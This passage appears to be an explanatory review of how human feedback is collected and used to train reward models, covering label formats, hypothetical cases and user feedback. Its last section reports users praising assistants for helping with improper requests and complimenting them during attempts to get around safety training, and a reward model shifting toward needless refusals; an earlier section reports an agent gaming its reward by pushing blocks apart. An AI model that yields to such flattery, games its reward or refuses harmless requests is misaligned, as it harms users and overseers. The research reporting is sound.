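Annotators chose the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% of tasks against 36.5%). Their helpfulness ratings favoured the second answer by a similar margin. Either the second answer came more often from a stronger model, or annotators favoured what they had read most recently. Randomising the order would have distinguished between these explanations.

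The researchers filtered the labels heavily before training on them. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped the task if these were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping tasks whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. Much of the rise is automatic, because removing labels that disagree makes the remaining ones agree more. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore the better guide to how far annotators agree about the direction and strength of a preference.

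### Training on the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Two variants use the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3, together with the score difference d between the chosen and the rejected answer:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(d)

The margin loss requires a bigger score gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training set three times. If the chosen answer in such a pair already scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the plain loss is 0.13, the scaled loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31. The margin loss therefore keeps pushing the scores apart long after the other two have nearly stopped.

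Both variants change what a score means. Suppose six annotators out of ten find one answer much better and the other four find the other answer slightly better. If the developers train on all ten labels, the plain loss gives the first answer a lead of 0.41, which corresponds to the 60% who chose it. The scaled loss counts the labels as 18 against 4 and gives a lead of 1.5. The margin loss gives about 2.4. Developers may want strong preferences to count for more, but a lead of 1.5 no longer means that 82% of people would choose that answer. Differences in how annotators use the scale also become a problem again, because an annotator who says "much better" freely has three times the influence of a cautious one.

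The Nvidia researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on the different kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
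| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Comparisons, model states only the winner | 90.0 |
| Comparisons, model writes reasons and then the winner | 88.1 |

The extrapolated model takes the change in the network's weights from the ratings-only model to the combined one and makes it about one and a half times as large. This adjustment is made after training and is unrelated to the labels, so 93.7 is the fairer measure of what ratings and comparisons achieve together.

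RewardBench has 2,985 items, and at scores around 93, chance could easily shift a result by half a point. The gap between the regression model and the scaled Bradley-Terry model is therefore too small to show which is better, and even the advantage of combining the formats is small enough to need a second test. The gap between the plain and scaled losses is more believable, and it suggests that discarding the strength of a preference wastes information. The overall scores also average out differences between kinds of item. The plain Bradley-Terry model scored higher than the regression model on reasoning, 97.9 to 95.8, but lower on safety, 90.5 to 94.6.

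The models in the last two rows both read the two answers together and generate text, but the one trained to explain its choice using human-written reasons was less accurate than the one trained only to name the winner. The researchers suspect that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively by itself than by copying people's explanations. They caution that the training set had fewer than 7,000 tasks and that annotators wrote their reasons in free form, so better-organised reasons might help.

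These scores all date from October 2024, when 94.1 was the highest on a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models. They compare the formats on one dataset at that time and don't indicate how good reward models are today.

### Which format people use more consistently

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used machine translation to test the common assumption that comparing two things is easier than rating one. They arranged 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks into 400 pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated single translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 others compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Each student saw some items twice.

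In the study's best-known result, ratings were more reliable than comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 against 0.39. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) repeat these figures in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* and write that the common assumption was false for machine translation.

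The full results do not support such a firm verdict. With all the students included, alpha was almost the same for the two formats, 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardising the ratings raised their alpha to 0.28. The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 appear only after the researchers removed the students who were least consistent with themselves, using a different cut-off for each group. This left 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 students who made comparisons. On repeated items, average self-agreement was higher for comparisons (0.51) than for ratings (0.40), though with so few students this difference could be chance. The students found comparing slightly easier. The 2018 paper calls the reliability of the two formats comparable, which is the safer reading.

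Ratings produced the better reward model. The researchers trained one model on each kind of label and compared its scores with an automatic measure of translation error. Higher scores went with lower error for both models, with a correlation of 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparison model. Training a translation system with the ratings model raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while training with the comparison model raised it to 27.8.

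Human reliability can't be the main reason for this, because the same gap appeared when the students' labels were replaced with ones computed automatically from reference translations, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.13. In a dataset this small, a rating may provide more usable information than a comparison because it places a translation on a common scale, while a comparison relates it to only one other translation. It is unclear whether that advantage would persist with tens of thousands of labels, and the study used small neural networks that predate large language models.

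### Demonstrations, corrections and stops as choices

Chat assistants learn mostly from comparisons, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a very limited way for people to give feedback. To use other forms, developers need some way of turning them into scores. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a general method in 2020, called reward-rational choice. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where

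probability of a choice ∝ e^(β × reward of that choice)

and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she nearly always picks the best. When there are only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β added. If one option leads by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

Forms of feedback differ in the options a person chooses between. Someone who corrects an answer has chosen the corrected version over the original, and someone who presses a robot's emergency stop has chosen for it to stand still rather than carry on. Someone who gives a demonstration has chosen it over everything else they could have done, so a single demonstration stands for many comparisons.

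With this method, developers can train one reward model on several forms of feedback, but they have to guess which options the person had in mind and how reliable she is with each form. This is hardest with demonstrations. If an annotator writes an answer about sertraline and the developers assume she chose it from all possible answers, the reward model will learn to score every other answer lower, including better ones that only a pharmacist could have written. She might have recognised those as better if she had seen them, which is a good reason to prefer comparisons when judging answers is easier than writing them.

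### An experiment with six forms of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated control tasks, such as making a model cheetah run or merging a car into traffic. They generated around 10,000 items of each form from the simulators' known rewards, without human participants. They then trained a reward model on each set and an agent on each reward model.

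The results varied widely between tasks. Agents trained on some forms of feedback matched an expert in three tasks but fell well short in others. Descriptions generally did best and were the least affected by added errors, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Comparisons had no general advantage. Averaging the reward models for all six forms matched the best single form in the cheetah task but did no better than a typical single form in a walking task.

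Descriptions did well largely because of how the researchers simulated them. They grouped similar moments of behaviour into clusters and gave the reward model the average true reward of each cluster. To give the same feedback, a person would have to supply thousands of accurate numbers for situations such as "the left leg is bent at this angle while moving at that speed". A human annotator's description, such as "don't exaggerate danger", is much vaguer. The researchers also made comparisons easier by leaving out pairs with nearly equal rewards, which people would find hardest to judge. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from all six forms if the feedback is good, but it can't show which form people give best because the feedback was simulated.

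Some reward models produced good agents even though their scores correlated poorly with the true reward, while others produced poor agents despite a high correlation. Developers choosing between forms of feedback should therefore check how the trained system behaves as well as how accurate the reward model is.

### How far each form can narrow the reward

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They assume that people never make mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with only the weights to be learned.

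A small example shows how this works for demonstrations. Let the reward of an answer be a × accuracy + b × warmth, with both weights positive, and let there be only four possible answers:

- P has accuracy 3 and warmth 1.
- Q has accuracy 2 and warmth 4.
- R has accuracy 2 and warmth 0.
- S has accuracy 1 and warmth 4.

Suppose an annotator gives positive weights a and b to two qualities of an answer, and that four possible answers P, Q, R and S score 3a + b, 2a + 4b, 2a and a + 4b. If she writes P as her demonstration, we can infer that P scores higher than the other three. P scores higher than Q only if a is more than three times b, and P then scores higher than R and S as well. More demonstrations would not narrow the range further, since she would write P every time. But if she also compares R with S, neither of which is her best answer, and prefers S, then a must be less than four times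 b. The two kinds of feedback together place the ratio of a to b between 3 and 4.

The general proof is similar. Every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to a restricted comparison, so someone who can make all possible comparisons learns everything the other forms reveal. If at least one comparison also adds something the other form does not, as the researchers assume, then comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights.

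The proofs are sound, but their results are weaker than they seem because they require unlimited feedback without errors and allow comparisons between behaviours that start from different situations. For a chat assistant, annotators would have to judge whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about sertraline, which they rarely do. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, comparisons lose their advantage over corrections, because unlimited amounts of either rule out exactly the same weights. Comparisons still have an advantage over demonstrations, as the example shows.

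The ranking of feedback types changes when there is little feedback. Larian and colleagues tested each type with five queries in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most, because each one implies many comparisons. Comparisons had nearly caught up after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops still left a wide range of possible weights.

Which cases people give feedback on can matter more than the form of the feedback. In another simulated world, where the main danger was lava, the agent learned more from emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons. People stop a robot just before it reaches the lava, whereas two random routes seldom differ in whether they touch it. The researchers also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain if nothing that happens there reveals the weight of some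 feature. Similarly, a reward model cannot learn how much warmth matters from any number of labels if the two answers in each pair are equally warm.

### Matching the form to the task

The right form of feedback depends on the task. For a chat assistant, a sensible default is to have the same annotator rate both answers, then compare them and record how strongly she prefers one. She has to read both answers anyway, and the ratings show how good each answer is, which a comparison doesn't. In the one matched test of the two formats, combining them did at least as well as using either alone.

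| Task | Form | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an assistant by reinforcement learning | Comparisons with strength of preference | Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter | Follows from the formulas; one test found that using strength helps |
| Discarding examples below a fixed standard | Ratings | The score needs a level | Follows from the formulas; scale use remains a problem |
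| Learning from a few hundred labels | Ratings, standardised for each person | Each label places an output on a common scale | One small translation study |
| Judging many answers to one prompt | Rankings | One ordering settles many pairs | Arithmetic only; the pairs are not independent |
| Starting with very little feedback from a skilled person | Demonstrations | Each one implies many comparisons | Simulation with error-free feedback |
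| Repairing good answers that have a specific fault | Corrections | The edit shows what was wrong | Reasoning only; in simulation, corrections narrowed the reward slowly |
| Preventing rare and obvious dangers in robots | Emergency stops | People react at the moments that matter | One simulated world |
| Teaching a rule that covers many cases | Descriptions | One statement applies to many outputs | Simulation with unrealistically precise descriptions |

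## Using judgments about hypothetical cases

Whatever form of feedback developers choose, they need cases for people to judge. They can take these from the system's past behavior or invent hypothetical cases, which describe or simulate situations that the annotator isn't in and that may never occur.

One reason to invent cases is that some behaviour is rare or dangerous. Developers would rather learn how annotators score the advice "stop your tablets tonight" before an assistant gives it to anyone. Another reason is that invented cases can differ in a single respect, which real conversations rarely do. Developers can write two versions of the man's message about sertraline that differ only in whether he will wait for his appointment. If annotators prefer answer A for one version and answer B for the other by more than chance would explain, his willingness to wait must be the cause.

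### How ReQueST generates cases

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that automatically generates hypothetical cases for agents that act in an environment, such as cars and robots.

The trolley problem illustrates why judgments about hypothetical cases are needed. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and the driver can divert it onto a track with one person. Suppose that in all the training cases, either one track is empty or the trolley is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who refuses to divert harm onto a bystander would then give identical labels. They disagree only when the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty. Such cases hardly ever happen, so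 somebody has to construct them.

ReQueST works as follows:

1. The developers record behaviour in the environment (random actions, in most of these experiments) and train a model that predicts what each action leads to.
2. A selection rule searches that model for a useful trajectory, meaning a sequence of situations and actions.
3. A person watches the trajectory and labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.
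4. The developers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and go back to step 2, until the person is satisfied with what it scores high and low.
5. The agent then plans its actions using the two learned models.

The reward for a step is the average value of the three labels, weighted by the probability the reward model assigns to each. In one experiment, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe would score 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the agent would avoid it.

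The search in step 2 looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory fits the selection rule, p is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four rules, each of which produces its own trajectory in every round:

| Selection rule | Trajectory shown | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
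| Uncertainty | One on which four copies of the reward model disagree | Settle what the labels so far leave open |
| High predicted reward | One that the reward model scores very high | Catch bad behaviour that it mistakes for good |
| Low predicted reward | One that it scores very low | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour |
| Novelty | One unlike those already labelled | Cover more ground early on, when disagreement is a poor guide |

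The rule for high predicted reward was useful in a simple navigation task. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going past the goal in the same direction was also good. The rule therefore produced positions in the far corner, and the user's neutral labels corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

### What the ReQueST experiments found

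Reddy and colleagues tested the method in three settings, using a program to simulate the user. The first was recognising handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and only 0 to 4 in the test. The second was a navigation task in which the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it in the test. The third was a car-racing video game, with the same conditions in training and test.

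The more usual approach is to ask about what an agent does in the training environment, either when it follows the current reward model or when it acts at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. In the navigation task, its reward model recognised every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap. The reward models trained the usual way recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

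The navigation result overstates ReQueST's advantage because agents in the training environment rarely reached the trap, which left the user little chance to label it, whereas ReQueST could present any position on the map for labelling. A fairer comparison is with cases drawn at random from the same learned model. ReQueST did clearly better than random sampling in car racing but only learned faster in the other two settings. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did about as well as the usual approach or worse. Invented cases seem to help when ordinary behaviour leaves gaps in the data. In car racing the gap was unsafe driving, and dropping the rule for low predicted reward did the most damage there.

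Cases also have to make sense to the person judging them. In car racing, the search at first produced incomprehensible trajectories, even with a high λ, so the researchers had to restrict it to sequences that were possible under the learned model. The navigation task needed the opposite setting, because the useful cases could not have occurred in training.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling 700 simulated clips by drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

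The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidents that happened while contractors were exploring. In another arena, an agent could raise its reward by pushing some blocks apart. The standard agent did that and largely ignored the apples, and only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

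Detailed labels mattered a good deal. When clips were labeled good, neutral or unsafe instead of with curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating one.

The experiment shows that people can label simulated behaviour well enough to train an agent. It doesn't test whether they judge simulated events as they would judge real ones, because contractors had instructions to draw the curves according to the distance from apples and dangers. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method relies to some extent on near misses. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so a person has little chance to mark the danger increasing. The method also can't help with dangers that people don't recognise when they see them.

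### Moral dilemmas as data

The best-known collection of judgments about invented moral cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Each case shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed, with one picture of the outcome if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Somebody dies in both outcomes, and the visitor must choose between them. The cases vary in the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are people or pets, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. By 2018 the website had collected about 40 million decisions, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Other researchers have used similar choices between invented patients to study who should receive a kidney.

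A picture like this presents as certain some things that a car could only estimate, such as that swerving will kill the pedestrian, and others that it could hardly determine, such as that she is an executive. It also leaves out a lot, including any history. Visitors have to fill in the missing details themselves, and one who assumes that airbags protect the passengers is judging a different case from one who doesn't.

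The forced choice also hides the opinion that a feature should not count. Suppose nine visitors in ten think the victims' sex is irrelevant and pick at random, while the tenth always spares the woman. The woman is then spared in 55% of cases (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers scores sparing the woman 0.2 higher than sparing the man. A car that always takes the higher-scoring option will therefore spare her every time, a rule that nine visitors in ten would object to.

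### Whether people do what they say

People may also act differently from how they answer a hypothetical question. In 2012, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm someone for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared hypothetical choices with choices made in the laboratory, using a trolley problem with mice. In the laboratory, 192 students each faced two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation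 and said whether they would press the button.

Of those who read the description, 34% said they would not press, compared with 16% who refused in the laboratory. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The students in the laboratory also thought, on average, that there was a 55% chance no shock would come. Excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results, but many of the rest were still unsure whether a shock would come, so their case was somewhere between real and hypothetical.

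All the students had also rated ten conventional dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several, on a 5-point scale. Among those who read the description, each extra point of average support for the sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. In the laboratory, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, an increase that could be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, although students who favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas had fewer doubts in the laboratory and felt less uncomfortable.

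Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, objected that a significant result and a non-significant one can be compatible. They tested the difference between 2.14 and 1.35 directly and found that chance could easily explain it. Their Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, was 3.47 in favour of no difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted that the study was too small for this test, but calculated a factor of 5.11 in favour of a stronger link with the hypothetical choice. Neither figure is strong enough to settle the matter. Any difference might also have a simpler explanation. The students who read the description did so after rating the ten dilemmas, while those in the laboratory had a gap of one or two weeks, and people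 become less consistent over that time anyway.

Later studies found a link between what people say they would do and what they do, though probably not a strong one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn's group put 794 participants in a room with three people who had agreed to receive real shocks. Participants could let two of them receive a painful shock or redirect it to the third. According to the abstract, participants' earlier answers to conventional dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

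When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn adds that the first choice did not help predict the second. These findings are compatible because, if 80% of people choose a given option in each round, two unrelated choices will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. Some participants also explained that the two people had each other, while the third was already sitting alone. Standard trolley problems don't include information about company or past suffering.

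In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) used money instead of pain. In the study, 301 people decided which of the other participants' one-dollar bonuses a trolley would destroy. Their answers to hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier predicted these choices. After so long, a wish to appear consistent is unlikely to explain the link, but losing a dollar is a much smaller harm than a death or a painful shock.

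The kind of harm may also matter. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had studied real trolley problems before the mouse experiment, including one in which participants decided how to distribute donated meals among children. Bostyn and Roets suspect that some results differ because taking away a benefit feels different from inflicting pain.

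### Behaviour or endorsement

People's answers about hypothetical cases are poor evidence of how they will act. For example, developers shouldn't treat the share of annotators who say they would wait three weeks to see a doctor as an estimate of the share of patients who will.

But most reward models are supposed to score what people approve of, and people don't always approve of what they do. Someone who hurts a stranger for money may well stand by her earlier statement that this is wrong. Participants in the mouse experiment also had only 20 seconds, with an experimenter behind them and no time to compare cases. Another reason to trust annotators' hypothetical answers is that annotators are judging someone else's decision when they score an assistant's answer. In *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended trolley problems partly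 by arguing that few people ever face such decisions, while many judge those who do.

On the other hand, people may give a hypothetical answer because it makes them look good. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for their results, along with the possibility that people misjudge situations they haven't experienced. The real situation can also reveal relevant facts that the description left out. Participants who switched to spread the pain had just watched someone suffer, and fairness to that person is a respectable moral reason. A better description might have brought the hypothetical and real answers closer together.

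So people's hypothetical answers probably show what they endorse better than their actual choices do when the real situation adds temptation or pressure, and worse when it adds relevant facts. None of these experiments tests this directly. Researchers would have to show people both their hypothetical answer and their actual choice and ask which one they stand by.

### One-step hypotheticals

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, proposes a limit on how far a hypothetical case should depart from everyday life. He observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, can bring up many more. A one-step hypothetical is a short prompt about something the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe.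 The aim is to learn what she thinks when she first meets the problem, as she is now, rather than what she would think if she were cleverer.

Armstrong wants the hypothetical question to be the first one a person is asked in some period, perhaps a week, because each question can change the person who answers it. A long series of questions would let an AI system shape the person's values when it was meant to learn them. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), he imagines asking someone what she would pay for a small violin. Her price varies with the time of day and rises if she is told, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. He estimates that she could answer one or two such questions before her attitude to the violin changed. A commenter replied that people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer, so the early answers may be the less valid ones.

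When an annotator judges several versions of a question, her later answers are better if she has learned or noticed something relevant, and worse if she is only trying to be consistent with her earlier ones. Developers with many annotators can partly avoid this problem by giving each version to different people.

Longer chains of supposition also give the annotator more chances to imagine the case wrongly. For example, a question might ask her to suppose that Neanderthals exist, can vote, and have formed a party that has won an election and wants to ban hunting. If she has a 90% chance of picturing each of these five steps as the writer intended, independently of the others, she gets all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In the other cases, she may answer sincerely but about a different scenario from the one the writer intended.

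Armstrong expects even one-step hypotheticals to produce more contradictions than ordinary questions, though he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. Limiting hypotheticals to one step is a sensible precaution, but his posts are conceptual and report no experiments to test that limit.

### Writing a case

**A hypothetical case should state the relevant facts.** The question "Is it acceptable to tell a man how to stop his antidepressant?" omits details that could change the answer. A better version gives the details of the sertraline case and adds that the man has said he will stop tonight whatever the assistant answers. The case should also make clear which facts are uncertain, such as whether he feels well if the assistant has only his word for it.

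The man's name, his spelling and the order of the answers should make no difference, so developers can change them at random and compare the labels. Suppose 70% of 200 annotators find the answer acceptable when his spelling is good, but only 55% of another 200 do when it is bad. This gap is about three times its standard error, so the annotators are probably reacting to the spelling. Developers need to choose carefully which details to treat as irrelevant. For example, changing the user's sex could change which medical advice is right, because a woman might be pregnant.

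Annotators should be allowed to answer "it depends", but they should have to name the missing fact, which also discourages them from using the option to avoid thinking. If many of them ask whether the man has relapsed before, the developers can write one case in which he has and another in which he hasn't. They should not record "it depends" as a tie.

Developers can use real conversations to check whether invented cases leave out something that matters. With the users' permission, they remove identifying details and summarise each conversation in the same form as the invented cases. One group of annotators judges the summaries and another judges the full conversations. With 200 conversations, the share on which the two groups' majorities differ has a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. Any two groups will normally differ on some cases, so a third group should also judge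 the full conversations to provide a baseline. If the group that read the summaries differs from a group that read the conversations much more often than the two conversation groups differ from each other, the summaries are leaving out something that matters, and the invented cases probably are too.

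## Using feedback from people who are using the system

The man who asked about stopping sertraline knows whether he will really wait three weeks for his appointment and whether he has tried to stop before, which no annotator can know. People judging a hypothetical case may choose differently when the case is real. That concern doesn't apply to his feedback, because he needs an answer and has to live with whatever he does next.

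Developers have much less control over feedback like his. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no particular reason to judge carefully. The usual checks don't work on them, because a company can't decide what users ask, insert test questions with known answers, or make people judge the same pair twice. Like any layperson, the man also probably can't tell that answer A exaggerates the danger.

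### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What the user does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Marks a single answer as good or bad | The views of everyone who doesn't click |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks the better of two answers to her own question | Whether either answer was good, and whether she read both |
| Follow-up message | Complains, says thanks, rephrases or moves on | A label, since someone has to interpret the words |
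| Engagement | Keeps chatting, comes back, or votes for a post | Any statement about quality |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the small group of users who choose to give them. In a hypothetical example, an answer satisfies 90% of users, 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, and 4% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down. About 69% of the clicks are then positive. A warmer version of the answer might satisfy the same people but lead 2% of the satisfied users to click thumbs up, which raises the positive share to 82%. A reward model trained on these clicks would score the warmer version higher, even though it satisfied no one new. The same problem arises whenever a quality of the answer affects who clicks.

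### Labels from follow-up messages

Follow-up messages require no extra work from users, and companies already have huge numbers of them. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on these messages without comparisons from hired annotators. The conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with OpenAI's GPT models. People could use the models for free in exchange for sharing their chat logs.

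The researchers first used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, meaning they contained no explicit feedback on the previous answer, while 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. In a sample the researchers read themselves, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were relevant follow-up questions, which might or might not mean that the user was happy.

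To build the training set, the same language model sorted messages into five levels. The researchers dropped the neutral level and numbered the others in order:

1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error or a missed instruction.
3. The user builds on the answer with evident interest.
4. The user says she is satisfied.

They then added about 12,000 positive labels by a rule of thumb. If a user praised one answer, a neutral message on a similar topic within two turns also counted as positive. In a spot check of 20 cases, 90% supported the rule. The final dataset had about 186,000 labels.

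Some of these labels are AI feedback rather than user feedback. The added labels enlarged the positive group by 29%, so it must have held about 42,000 labels before, or roughly a quarter of the total at that point. Yet in the first sample, only one in 18 messages with explicit feedback was positive. The sorting instructions probably explain much of the difference. The language model is told to rely on strong evidence in the user's message, but when a message is unclear, it may also judge the answer itself and mark a good one as level 3 or a poor one as level 1.

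The reward model learns from the labels by ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each answer it predicts three probabilities, that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is the sum of three yes-or-no losses:

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the correct side of k), for k = 1, 2, 3

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

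An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. The final score gives each step equal weight, so the step from rejection to correction counts as much as the step from interest to satisfaction. The loss doesn't require these steps to be equal.

### How WildReward compares

Peng and colleagues compared their model with eight conventional reward models on several standard tests. The version with 8 billion parameters did as follows:

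| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model | Conventional models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 1 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 3 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 7 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | 8 of 8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 4 of 8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 8 of 8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 5 of 8 |

Peng and colleagues describe their results as comparable or even superior to those of conventional models. That is fair for the tests as a whole, but not for RewardBench. The clearest success is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model still picks the factual answer when style and length favour the other one. The researchers think this is because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. Another possible reason is that they started from Qwen3, a newer language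 model than those most rivals are built on. Training the same Qwen3 model on ordinary comparisons would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

Variety among users also seemed to help. Models trained on the same amount of feedback from ten times as many people scored higher. This fits the earlier point that labels from people who share the same conditions provide less information than the same number of independent labels.

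WildReward's scores were also more comparable from one prompt to another. On 948 held-out conversations, it was better than conventional models at giving higher scores to answers users liked than to answers they disliked, even when the answers were to different prompts. Models can't learn this directly from comparisons, so it is plausible that ratings have an advantage. But the same pipeline produced the labels for training and testing, which favours WildReward.

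The researchers then used the reward model to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning stage. The assistant wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The assistant's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When all the pairs came from answers written before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

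### When users praise the wrong answers

Users sometimes complain because an assistant rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model without the correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where the request was harmless and answering was right. A few hundred labels therefore largely determined how the model treated refusals, and correcting them also made it prefer needless refusals more often.

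Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the same problem with praise. They studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from the Chatbot Arena site, where many people come to test chatbots. From each dataset they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random. The requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity. When the researchers read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise an assistant for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised answers came from conversations in which users were trying to get around the assistant's safety training and complimented it to encourage it to go further.

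The differences in toxicity were small, so this doesn't mean that most praise is for harmful answers. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common among answers that users praised, answers they criticized and randomly chosen answers. But the 572 labels show that rare errors can matter a great deal when they are all in the same direction.

The purpose of the site also mattered. Requests that led to praise were of higher quality than random ones in WildChat, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks, but of lower quality in the Arena data. Developers who combine such sources therefore mix praise for good work with praise that encourages the model to misbehave.

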